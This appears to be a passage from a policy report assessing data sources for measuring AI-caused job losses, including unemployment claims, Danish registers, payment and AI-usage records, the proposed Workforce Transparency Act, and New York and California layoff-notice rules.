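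The researchers tested whether claims respond to AI layoffs at all by studying six large employers that had announced mass layoffs and linked them to AI. They took the planned layoff dates, between March 2024 and April 2025, from WARN notices. Claims from these employers had been around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among workers in highly exposed occupations. An estimated 58% of those laid off filed within ten weeks.

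The test shows that large layoffs appear quickly in claims, but it is weaker evidence that the exposure score can identify layoffs caused by AI. A software company that dismissed developers because it had lost customers would produce the same spike in highly exposed claims, and the researchers did not compare the six employers with such firms. They also relied on company statements and press coverage to decide which layoffs AI had caused, so AI-washing could have affected the selection.

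The monthly figures are probably too coarse to show layoffs at a single employer. In one update, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* reported about 64,500 unemployment claims a month from jobs highly exposed to AI on the usage measure, averaged over three months. If a company laid off 1,000 people in these jobs and 58% of them filed claims, the average would rise by about 193, or 0.3%. Ordinary monthly changes can be several times larger, and the same update reported a fall of about 1,300.

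The tracker is much faster than wage records, since the June 2026 report included claims up to May 30. But people can claim only if they have lost a job, so neither Alder's unsuccessful applicants nor the clerks who left for better jobs would qualify. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims by young workers, which they put down to young workers being less likely to know about the benefits or to have worked long enough to get them. If firms were mostly leaving posts unfilled, that would explain both the drop in young hires in Tucker's data and the lack of a surge in California claims.

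### Danish surveys and registers

Denmark can connect firms' AI use to their employment records because Statistics Denmark runs both the surveys and the registers. It can select workers from the registers, survey them through their official digital mailboxes and link their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), it sent survey invitations to 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They worked in eleven occupations that AI could affect early, including office clerks, software developers, accountants and teachers. About 25,000 answered each time. The study relies mainly on the 2024 round, whose respondents came from 7,000 workplaces.

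The workers said whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. About 43% worked for an employer that did, and 6% reported a ban. Humlum and Vestergaard then used the registers to compare changes in pay and employment after November 2022 between people in the same occupation, allowing for age, gender and experience. They similarly compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't.

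Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't. The registers showed that this gap existed before ChatGPT, so it was not caused by AI, as researchers might have concluded from a survey alone. The gap did not widen afterwards, and the other estimates in the table were also close to zero.

| Outcome up to December 2024 | Groups compared | Effects the study rules out |
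|---|---|---|
| Workers' earnings | Chatbot users and non-users | Larger than 2% |
| Total hours at a workplace | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't | Larger than 2% |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs | The same workplaces | Larger than a third of a percentage point |
| Monthly job creation and destruction | The same workplaces | Larger than 0.5% of employment |

Results for individual occupations were less precise, and none was statistically significant. The study did detect some changes. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and by December 2024 they worked more in their latest occupation than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job. Nearly all workers, whether or not they used chatbots, said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

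An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version is less precise but reaches the same conclusion.

Young workers did lose ground in several of the Danish occupations, much as in the United States. The early-career share of jobs, about 8% to begin with, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated how much of this AI adoption could explain at most. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had suffered the largest loss their data allow, the effect on the whole group would be

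0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points.

They describe this as small, though it is nearly a quarter of the decline. Their central estimate is that adopters contributed nothing extra to the decline.

### Why the United States might differ

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Denmark is a good guide to other advanced economies. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and Danes use chatbots about as much. Most workers in the study negotiate pay every year, so wages had time to adjust. Collective agreements set teachers' pay centrally, but software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is more flexible, showed no effect either.

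Hosseini and Lichtinger nevertheless found that junior employment at American adopters had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters. The Danish data cover the same period, so timing can't explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that the studies define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were recruiting people to build generative AI into their operations, while a Danish employer counts as an adopter if its staff say that it encourages chatbots, which it can do without changing its operations. This explanation fits the finding of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that staff cuts were associated with changes to a firm's operations and not with employees' own use of AI.

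The Danish comparison is also weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Where employers took no initiative on AI, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Encouragement alone was associated with 18% daily use. If each daily user let employers cut a tenth of a full-time job's hours, total hours at the two kinds of workplace would differ by only about 1%, too little for the study to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard partly answer this by looking at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, where 28% of workers used one daily. They found no detectable effect there either.

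If firms cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, adopters and non-adopters may both cut it, and comparing them would not show the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes, along with general economic conditions, as possible reasons for the fall in early-career jobs. They give several reasons to think adoption itself had little effect on non-adopters, including that the eleven occupations kept a stable share, about 20%, of the country's total hours and earnings.

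The study is strong evidence that encouraging chatbot use did not by itself cut jobs or pay in Denmark by the end of 2024. It provides little evidence about AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, which have improved greatly since then.

### Matching American firms' answers to their pay records

The Census Bureau could do something similar, because it knows which firms answered its AI questions and holds records of their workers' pay. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) matched firms in the 2023 Annual Business Survey to W-2 forms, which employers file each year to report each employee's pay for tax. The forms don't list occupation, so they took it from the American Community Survey, which supplied an occupation for about 16% of the forms, leaving roughly 500,000 observations.

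One study compared workers within the same firm and year at firms that had adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. After adoption, the tenth of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had wage growth 2 to 3% higher than their colleagues'. They were no more likely to see their earnings drop to a very low level, which the researchers used as a sign of a layoff. But exposed workers' wage growth was about 6 to 7 points lower at shrinking adopters than at adopters with steady headcounts, so the average gain hides losses at firms that cut staff.

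These results mostly predate generative AI, and Chequer and colleagues caution that the 2023 survey may not capture its effects. They have also linked 2024 W-2 forms to answers from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The linked data would cover firms using chatbots, but as of July 2026 Census had not yet released the results.

Their method follows the pay of people who already work at a firm, so it wouldn't reveal that Alder had stopped hiring, but the quarterly wage records would. Roughly 21,000 of the firms that answered the survey's latest AI supplement used AI. Census could compare each firm's hiring of young workers before and after it began using AI, without asking employers another question. Goldschlag argues for more support for research on such individual records, which often contain more variation than published tables and so make it easier to establish cause and effect.

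The matched data would still be limited by the survey's low response rate, and adopters would still differ from other firms in ways besides AI use. Even with quarterly records, a researcher would need several quarters after adoption to see a pattern, plus the four to six months that the data take to arrive.

### Adding occupation, hours and workplace

Another proposal is to make the wage records more detailed. Beech reports that a growing number of states have added items such as job title, total hours and job location. Alaska has long required each worker's occupation and place of work, and Washington State, which already collected hours, added occupation in late 2022. But Census can't produce national figures from these details as long as only some states collect them.

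The change would require Alder to add a job title to each line of a report it already files. Its records would then show sixty claims clerks in January and forty-two in December. Data on hours would show whether a clerk's pay fell because of shorter weeks or a lower rate. Location matters more for a company with several offices, because without it a state may not know which town is losing the work or where to send retraining money.

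These details would also help narrow down the cause without asking employers to name one. If Alder lost a large client, it would probably need fewer claims adjusters as well as fewer clerks, whereas if AI took over the forms, only the number of clerks would fall. An analyst could look for a drop in clerks alone across many insurers and check whether the pattern was stronger at firms that had told Census they used AI. Moving the clerks' work to a contractor abroad would produce the same pattern, so the records could suggest that AI was the cause but not prove it.

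Employers have less reason to distort wage records than answers to a question about AI. A job title entered by a payroll clerk isn't a statement about company strategy, and the state can check reported earnings when a former worker claims benefits. But a change in titles can be accidentally misleading. If Alder renamed its forty-two remaining clerks "claims specialists", the occupation would seem to have disappeared there in one quarter. Analysts could catch this by tracking individual workers, since the same people would still be at Alder under a new title.

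Employers would have to classify every job, and state agencies would have to change their filing systems and check the entries. Classification would take little work for Alder, where a single code covers all sixty clerks, and more for a company with thousands of titles. Nearly a third of workers in ADP's files have no job title, which suggests how much work would be involved. States could ask for plain titles and assign the codes themselves, which would save employers some work, but the agencies would then have to interpret entries such as "associate II".

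## Spending and usage records from payment firms and AI developers

Wage records cover nearly every job but don't show which firms use AI. Payment companies and AI developers have more of this information, because payment companies process what businesses spend on AI and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI handle the requests. Both publish summaries of their records, and a bill in the U.S. Senate would create an official channel for the developers' data.

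### How Ramp infers adoption

Ramp supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. Its customers upload receipts and invoices, and Ramp extracts the text and looks for AI products among the merchant names and line items. A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for one, even if only for a single chatbot subscription. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses.

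*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026. Kent Applied gives Census adoption rates of 24.2% for the two weeks to October 18 and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1. FRED Blog presented Ramp's September rate as the share of all businesses paying for AI, but it covers only Ramp's customers.

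The definitions alone would lead one to expect the Census rate to be higher. A firm that uses only a free chatbot should answer yes to the Census Bureau, but Ramp would not count it. The table compares Ramp's September figures with Census figures for the period to October 4. (The two sources define size differently, and the Census figures by size, from Willison, are averages of six survey rounds.)

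| Businesses | Ramp | Census |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.9% | 24.6% |
| Small | 50.0% | 21–24% (under 50 workers) |
| Large | 65.7% | 40.7% (250 or more workers) |
| Health care | 42.5% | 27.6% |

Ramp's customers are larger than most American firms, but size explains little of the gap between Ramp's AI adoption rate and the Census rate, because even Ramp's small customers have twice the Census rate. Ramp says that software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, but that its customers grow faster than the average business and adopt technology sooner. These differences are probably the main reason for the gap.

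AI adoption in health care is below average in Ramp's data but above average in the Census data. Clinics may be using AI that came with their medical software, which would not appear as a separate purchase. If so, payment records could rank industries wrongly as well as overstating the national rate.

The amount a firm spends on AI is more useful for studying jobs than whether it spends anything. In September, the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee, while the median among the top 1% was about $9,570. Spending is an imperfect measure of use because prices are falling. Among customers that use Ramp to track tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, the number of tokens used rose 37.1% in the four weeks to October 23, while spending rose 8.9%.

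Ramp has also begun to classify AI spending by department. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of classified spending in October, up from 0.8% in June. A government watching for displacement could learn within weeks, faster than from any official source, that an occupation deserved attention. Kharazian suggests that these teams may be deploying chatbots, but the payments don't confirm this or show whether the teams need fewer people.

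Quickly published figures are somewhat less accurate. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised July's spending figure for the top 1% of firms from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee after late transactions arrived. Better tracking of Google's models raised the company's measured adoption rate from 1–2% to about 4%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

### Spending that the index misses

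Ramp (2025) argued that its adoption rate may still be too low because it leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts. AI bundled into other software is a growing problem for this measure. Google now includes its Gemini chatbot in its office software by default, and Microsoft gives business users some Copilot features free. The Information reported that such offers could lead firms to cancel paid subscriptions. Measured adoption would then fall even if employees used AI as much as before. JPMorganChase's measure, based on small businesses' payments, also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other products.

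Ramp's researchers look for purchases such as language models, coding agents and computing capacity. They might not count Alder Claims as an adopter even if it were a Ramp customer, because the invoice for its claims system might say only "annual license". Software that does the clerks' work but is sold under an ordinary product name may be the hardest kind to spot.

Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that payments can also overstate use, because a firm may pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open, and that Ramp can miss what its customers buy through other channels. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, uses data from the payment company Stripe to track payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses, whose combined revenue roughly doubled in a year. The index avoids the bias toward Ramp's customers, but it doesn't show which employers are buying.

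### Linking spending to employment

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp payments to Revelio's workforce records for 21,559 firms. It counted a firm as an adopter once the firm had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, then grouped adopters by their initial AI spending per employee. The top third, the high-intensity group, averaged $33.67 per employee per month, and the rest averaged $2.78.

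Even before adopting AI, adopters were growing faster than firms that never adopted it. The researchers therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using only the months before those firms adopted. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at high-intensity firms was 10.2% higher than predicted from the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Headcount at low-intensity firms was 0.6% lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

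The study concludes that its results counter predictions of broad job loss. They are weaker evidence than that, because the growth occurred at small firms:

workers at high-intensity firms = 1,664 firms × 26.7 = about 44,000

workers at low-intensity firms = 3,969 firms × 193.4 = about 768,000

The high-intensity group therefore had about 5% of adopters' workers, and growth of 10.2% would add about 4,500 jobs. The estimate for the low-intensity group has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, or 24,000 jobs. The calculation is rough because the study weights every firm equally, but it shows that the data are compatible with a net loss of jobs among adopters.

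It is also doubtful that AI caused the growth. A high-intensity firm with 27 employees initially spent about $900 a month on AI, yet the estimated effect by month 18 was 32% more staff. A firm that has just raised money or won a large customer may buy AI and hire people at the same time. Venture investors had funded 34% of adopters, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones does not solve this problem if the money determines when a firm adopts. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the high-intensity group already differed significantly from its comparison group. In separate analyses by sector, the gains were significant only in information, which includes software.

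The result seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, who also used Revelio data and found that junior employment fell at adopters. But their adopters averaged 546 employees, so they resemble the low-intensity firms more than the high-intensity ones. At low-intensity firms, the entry-level share of the workforce fell by about half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant drop.

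Payment records can show spending on independent contractors, whom wage records leave out. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp data to study firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT. These firms later cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. Each dollar cut from freelancer spending was associated with about three cents more spent on AI. The small ratio could mean that AI did the same work for far less, or that most of the cuts had other causes. The pattern is still evidence of substitution that payroll data would miss.

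### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Usage records come from the developers, who can see what people ask a model to do. The Anthropic Economic Index uses samples of conversations with Claude, including a million for the March 2026 edition, according to The Decoder. An automated system matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the Labor Department database behind the exposure scores, without revealing any individual conversation. A request to draft a letter about an insurance claim might match a claims clerk's task, even if the person asking was a lawyer or the policyholder.

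The system also sorts conversations into automating and complementary use, the categories the ADP study drew on. Automating use includes conversations in which the person only passes back results, such as error messages for Claude to fix. Complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, includes revising work with Claude, asking for an explanation and having Claude check work already done.

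The balance between automation and assistance depends on how people reach the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which lets other software send requests to Claude, was automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat website. Anthropic (2026) found a slight shift toward assistance in both by February 2026. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) uses samples frequent enough to show hourly patterns and adds a survey on how people think AI is changing their work.

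OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable research. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted messages by topic and by whether the user wanted information, wanted the model to produce something, or was expressing a feeling. It covered consumer accounts but not business ones, where an employer is more likely to be handing work to the model. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) matched 200,000 Copilot conversations to work activities in O*NET and distinguished what the user was trying to do from what the model did. When a user asks how to fix a printer, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the model's is giving technical advice. The model's activity is the better clue to whose job it could affect, in this case a support technician's.

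Anthropic describes its measures as "a leading indicator of AI's potential economic impacts". That may be right, and the ADP study found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more automating use. But the conversations don't show whether anyone lost a job. Automating use rises when a clerk has Claude write a whole letter and spends the time saved on difficult claims, and also when a firm has Claude write the letters and stops hiring clerks.

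The developer often can't identify the employer either. If Alder's software supplier runs its product on Claude, Anthropic's customer is the supplier, and Alder's claims arrive mixed with those of every other insurer the supplier serves. Changes in market share also distort trends in a developer's records. Anthropic's share of token spending among the Ramp customers that track it rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in four weeks in the fall of 2026. Anthropic's records would show rising use even if businesses had only switched from another developer.

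Some researchers look for signs of automation in when AI is used. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reported that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of card transactions. Ramp concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This is reasonable evidence against software agents running around the clock, but weaker evidence against displacement. Alder's system would also be busy on weekdays, because most claims arrive then.

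### The Workforce Transparency Act

U.S. senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* on April 30. The bill would let AI developers and their larger business customers send usage data to the Department of Labor. The data would cover the kinds of tasks people use AI for, broken down where feasible by state or metropolitan area, by age group and over time. The department would publish the combined results in a database and report to Congress every year.

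The bill makes participation voluntary, and federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The data could not identify an employer, and participants would have to leave out anything their contracts make confidential. The only sanction is a court order, which the department could seek if a company knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data. None of the listed items concerns hiring, layoffs or headcount.

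OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the bill. In *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, OpenAI's policy head for the United States and Canada, Chan Park, says that better public data would let governments base policy on evidence instead of speculation, while protecting privacy. Park adds that this transparency is essential to sharing AI's benefits broadly. Microsoft's statement mentions productivity gains and new jobs but not job losses.

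The best argument for a voluntary system is that developers already publish data, some of it unflattering, without being required to. Anthropic disclosed that most business use of its API was for automation. Kharazian, whose employer sells tools for managing AI spending, has written repeatedly about weak demand for AI. The bill could also improve on separate company reports by recommending common formats and task categories, so that data from different developers could be combined.

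But companies would still choose what to send. Suppose a developer's chat and API traffic are equal in volume, and 50% of the chat traffic and 77% of the API traffic is automating. The true share is 63.5%, but a developer that submitted only its chat data would report 50% without misrepresenting anything. If a company with a lot of automating use stopped contributing, the national figures would show less automation. Outsiders might not notice that the company had stopped, because the database could not attribute data to individual contributors.

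AI developers' commercial interests conflict, since they want employers to believe that AI saves labor and lawmakers to believe that it helps workers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) calls business adoption a key metric for investors as Anthropic and OpenAI move toward possible stock market listings. Ramp's advice also goes further than its evidence. In *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) tells business owners who have seen no gains from AI to "keep at it", based on a correlation found mainly among small, fast-growing firms.

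The data would also arrive late, because companies could submit only information at least 91 days old. Anthropic, by contrast, published its March 2026 report within weeks of collecting the February conversations. The submissions could not identify employers, so researchers could not match them to wage records, whereas workers' survey answers in Denmark were matched to the country's registers.

A less prominent provision may be more useful for measuring displacement. It would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics set up a working group to publish or improve public data on employment by age and occupation, the combination that made the ADP study possible. That work would not require any AI company's cooperation.

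## Layoff notices that ask about AI in New York, California and Connecticut

Layoff notices can show which employers are cutting jobs, which AI developers' records can't. An employer that plans a large layoff must tell the government the site, the timing and the jobs affected. Since March 2025, New York has also asked whether automation played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none said yes. Yet employers publicly blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced nationwide from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total. California and Connecticut have now passed laws that put a similar question to employers in different words.

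### Which layoffs require a notice

The federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give sixty days' notice of large layoffs. According to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, the requirement applies when an employer lays off at least fifty workers at a single site. Those workers must also make up at least a third of the site's workforce, unless the employer lays off 500 or more there or is closing the whole site or a whole unit of it.

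Several states have stricter rules than the federal law. The table compares the federal thresholds with those of New York and California. The California thresholds come from the legal text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). Connecticut's new AI question applies only to employers that must file under the federal law.

| | Federal | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more workers | 50 or more full-time workers in the state | 75 or more workers at a site in the past year |
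| Layoff that requires a notice | 50 workers, if they are a third of the site; otherwise 500 | 25 full-time workers, if they are a third of the site; otherwise 250 | 50 workers at a site within 30 days |
| Notice period | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |

Suppose an insurer with 200 full-time workers in one office lays off 55 of them, a few from each department. That is 27.5% of the office, so neither federal nor New York law requires a notice, but California law does. Even if Alder had dismissed its eighteen clerks on a single day instead of waiting for them to leave, it would not have had to file a notice anywhere.

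Federal notices list the job titles affected and the number of workers in each, which most state wage records lack. Employers don't have to give a reason for the layoff unless they want to justify giving less than sixty days' notice. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to sixty days of back pay and benefits, plus a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. No federal agency enforces the WARN Act, so workers or local governments have to sue.

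### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would require employers to disclose whether their use of AI was behind a layoff. Clark and Foreman report in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that she wanted data on how technology might affect workers. In March, the state's Department of Labor added the question to a form that employers file at least ninety days before a mass layoff or closure. No other state had asked companies this, according to Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

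The question is a checkbox that employers tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and they then name the technology responsible. As of May 2026, no notice had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Companies instead gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a move. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article from December, still reported no notice citing AI, but it seems to refer to the same first year.

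If every company had answered truthfully, a count of zero would limit how common such layoffs could be. Suppose that automation contributed to the layoffs at a certain share of companies, and that each of those companies ticked the box. Then

chance that none of 160 companies ticks the box = (1 − share)^160.

If automation had contributed to layoffs at 1% of these companies, the chance of a zero count would be 20%, so zero would not be surprising. The chance would be 4% if the share were 2%, and less than 0.1% if it were 5%. Either automation contributed to layoffs at very few of these companies, or some of them left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

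The wording makes the second possibility more likely, because the question covers any automation that contributed to the layoffs, including warehouse machinery and self-service checkouts. It would be odd if none of 160 companies making large layoffs had automated any of the work. But many notices concern closures and lost contracts, where automation may have played no part, so the number of companies that should have ticked the box but didn't could be small.

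### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts AI layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help the workers they lay off find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. It has listed AI as a reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the tally reflects what employers say and does not independently measure what caused the cuts.

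The tally counts planned cuts, some of which are spread over years. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's release for November, counted 75,321 announced cuts that month, 71% more than in October. Consumer products companies announced the most, 16,807. Procter & Gamble had said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. The tally therefore probably counted most of a four-year plan in a single month, although some of the jobs may be eliminated through retirements and the company could still change its plans.

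Such large announcements make the AI share of cuts vary widely from month to month. By July 2026, employers had blamed AI for 112,713 of 477,033 announced cuts, or 24%. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports a 28% share for November, which works out to about 21,000 jobs. Subtracting both from the year's total leaves about 8,700 AI cuts for August to October, or 6% of the cuts announced in those months. The monthly numbers depend on when a few large companies publish their plans, so the low share is unlikely to mean that AI nearly stopped displacing workers in those months.

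AI-washing could inflate the tally because one statement can determine the reason recorded for a whole layoff. Suppose a company with falling sales cuts 1,000 jobs, 300 because software has taken over the work and 700 because it has fewer customers. If it tells investors that it is "reorganizing around AI", Challenger would probably record 1,000 AI cuts. The real mix is unknown, but if every announcement in the tally had this one, AI would account for about 43,000 cuts in 2026, or 6% of the total instead of 21%.

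The trend since last year is consistent with some relabeling. From January to November 2025, employers blamed AI for 54,694 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025). They attributed another 293,753 to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government. Leaving out the government campaign in 2025 and AI in both years gives

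other announced cuts in 2025 = 1,170,821 − 293,753 − 54,694 = 822,374

other announced cuts in 2026 = 692,510 − 142,393 = 550,117

Cuts for other reasons fell by a third while cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%. Some companies that would have blamed the economy in 2025 may have blamed AI in 2026, or business conditions may have improved while AI displaced more workers. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

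Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-postings company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. That is a fair reading of the total, since even 142,393 jobs is a small share of employment when Baslandze and colleagues put 502,000 jobs at under 0.4%. The tally could still be right about particular companies.

The tally can also be too low because it leaves out companies that automate work but describe the cuts as restructuring, and companies like Alder that never announce anything.

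### Why the two counts disagree

The figures differ partly because they cover different layoffs. Challenger's tally covers the whole country, and New York accounted for only 7% of the cuts announced in November. The AI layoffs may also have been mostly at technology companies, which announced 26% of all cuts in 2026 and have many of their offices in California. Challenger's tally counts jobs, while New York's figure counts companies, so a few very large companies could produce a 21% share in the tally even if only a small fraction of employers blamed AI.

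Many announced cuts also never lead to a notice. In California, Challenger counted 12,200 announced cuts in November. Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs November 2026* (2026), which compiles state data, lists 205 notices covering 6,757 workers that the state processed in the thirty days to November 30. The two counts don't cover exactly the same cuts, since a company may file weeks or months after an announcement, but notices seem to cover only about half as many jobs.

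These differences can explain why New York's figure would be well below 21%, but they don't easily explain a figure of zero. Some layoffs that employers publicly linked to AI did lead to WARN notices. For example, all six California employers in Hyman and colleagues' study had filed them.

Employers may please investors by talking about AI savings, but ticking the AI box on a state layoff notice brings them no benefit and exposes them to the legal and tax risks described earlier. The form is also probably filled in by human resources staff and lawyers, who have good reason to write as little as possible.

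Employers risk little by leaving New York's automation checkbox empty, because the state legislature never amended the WARN law to include the question, and the law's penalties are for failing to give notice on time. National Law Review explains that employers may wonder whether they have to answer, and that they have no definition of "technological innovation or automation" or guidance on whether the box is for layoffs due solely to technology. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state clarifies what counts and whether the answer is mandatory.

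Of these explanations, weak incentives probably matter most. Vague wording alone should have led some cautious companies to tick the box while others ignored it, whereas employers that consistently prefer to say no would never tick it. But if AI has mostly led employers to stop hiring, as the payroll and wage records suggest, then layoffs caused by AI and large enough to require a notice may be rare, and the correct count for New York could be a handful.

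Both sources start from named employers, so a researcher with Challenger's underlying list could identify the companies that publicly blamed AI for layoffs in New York and check what they told the state. If a company blamed AI in its press release but left the AI box on its state notice unchecked, it misinformed either its investors or the Department of Labor.

### California's SB 951

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. A California Assembly committee had pointed out that employers filing notices under Cal-WARN, the state's existing layoff law, didn't have to identify layoffs driven by AI. The new law requires them to do so if an AI system or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". Employers that meet this test must add four things to the notice:

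- the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the workers' occupations and locations;
- the job functions that the technology will take over;
- the type of AI system or other technology;
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices on its website, along with a statewide summary every quarter.

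This would produce much better data than a checkbox. An employer that cut 100 jobs, 40 of them because of a chatbot, would report the 40 and their occupations. Having to name the job functions also makes AI-washing harder. Human Resources Director observes that a plan that can't name the work it changes looks much like ordinary cost cutting, and an employer that blames AI for layoffs caused by falling sales would have trouble filling in that part of the notice. Workers also receive the notice, and they know whether a machine is about to do their jobs.

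The main weakness is that an employer can avoid all four items by deciding that AI was not a "substantial" cause, a term the law does not define. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, from the employment law firm Littler, notes that the coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. The existing civil penalty is up to $500 for each day without the required notice. None of the sections that SB 951 changes sets a penalty for leaving out AI, so a court might have to decide whether a notice that omits it counts as no notice at all. As in New York, an employer that admits to automation has more to write and gains nothing by it.

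Reports differ on when the law takes effect. The enacted text sets no date, so the law would normally take effect on January 1, 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but may be confusing the law with SB 947, a separate bill on automated firing decisions. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, from the law firm Wiley, gives July 1, 2027, as that bill's start date.

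From July to November 2026, California employers filed 622 notices covering 32,963 workers, or about 19,800 workers a quarter. If AI were a substantial cause of 21% of those layoffs, which is AI's share of layoffs in Challenger's tally, each quarterly summary would list roughly 4,200 workers. A number near zero would mean that California had the same problem as New York, or that the tally greatly overstates AI's role in layoffs large enough to require a notice.

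The terms will also differ from those in federal data. According to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence", the term now used in the Census Bureau's business survey. The name probably won't affect employers' answers much in either case.

### The hiring notice that California dropped

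SB 951 was originally much more ambitious. As the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins described it, the bill would have required ninety days' notice whenever AI eliminated the jobs of twenty-five workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. It would also have given affected workers the first chance at other positions with the employer, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version.

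Legislators weakened the bill in stages. By June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), it covered only layoffs of fifty or more workers within thirty days, and only if AI or other automation had caused them "in whole". An employer could probably have avoided coverage by citing any other reason for the layoff. The final version restored the broader "substantial part" wording but dropped the separate displacement law and instead added the questions to the existing notice.

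The biggest loss for measurement was a requirement that employers report hiring freezes caused by AI. Under a later version of the bill, an employer that stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI would have had to notify the Employment Development Department or pay up to $500 a day. The legislature replaced the requirement with a report on AI and hiring, which the department must submit by January 1, 2028.

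The enacted law still defines what the report should examine, a "technological cessation in hiring." This is a permanent end to hiring for a particular occupation or position, caused at least in part by the employer's use of AI or other automation, even if people in the occupation keep their jobs. The definition describes Alder, which still has forty-two clerks, better than any layoff law does. With such a notice, the state would have known that an insurer had stopped hiring clerks while the number of clerks was still falling.

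A hiring notice would also have had problems. Firms rarely decide to stop hiring for an occupation permanently, and Alder could have called its freeze temporary for years. An employer could also have kept a single advertisement online to show that it was still hiring. There would have been no dismissed workers to complain about a missing notice, and the applicants who lost out wouldn't have known to complain. To check compliance, the state would have needed wage records that list occupations, which California does not appear to collect.

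The report may not fill the gap, because the department could meet its obligation with a literature review and collect no new data. It must include at least one of four items, among them recommendations for a public notice requirement and a summary of existing research. Cost was probably not a decisive obstacle to doing more. For an earlier and broader version of the bill, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) reported an estimate of $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it.

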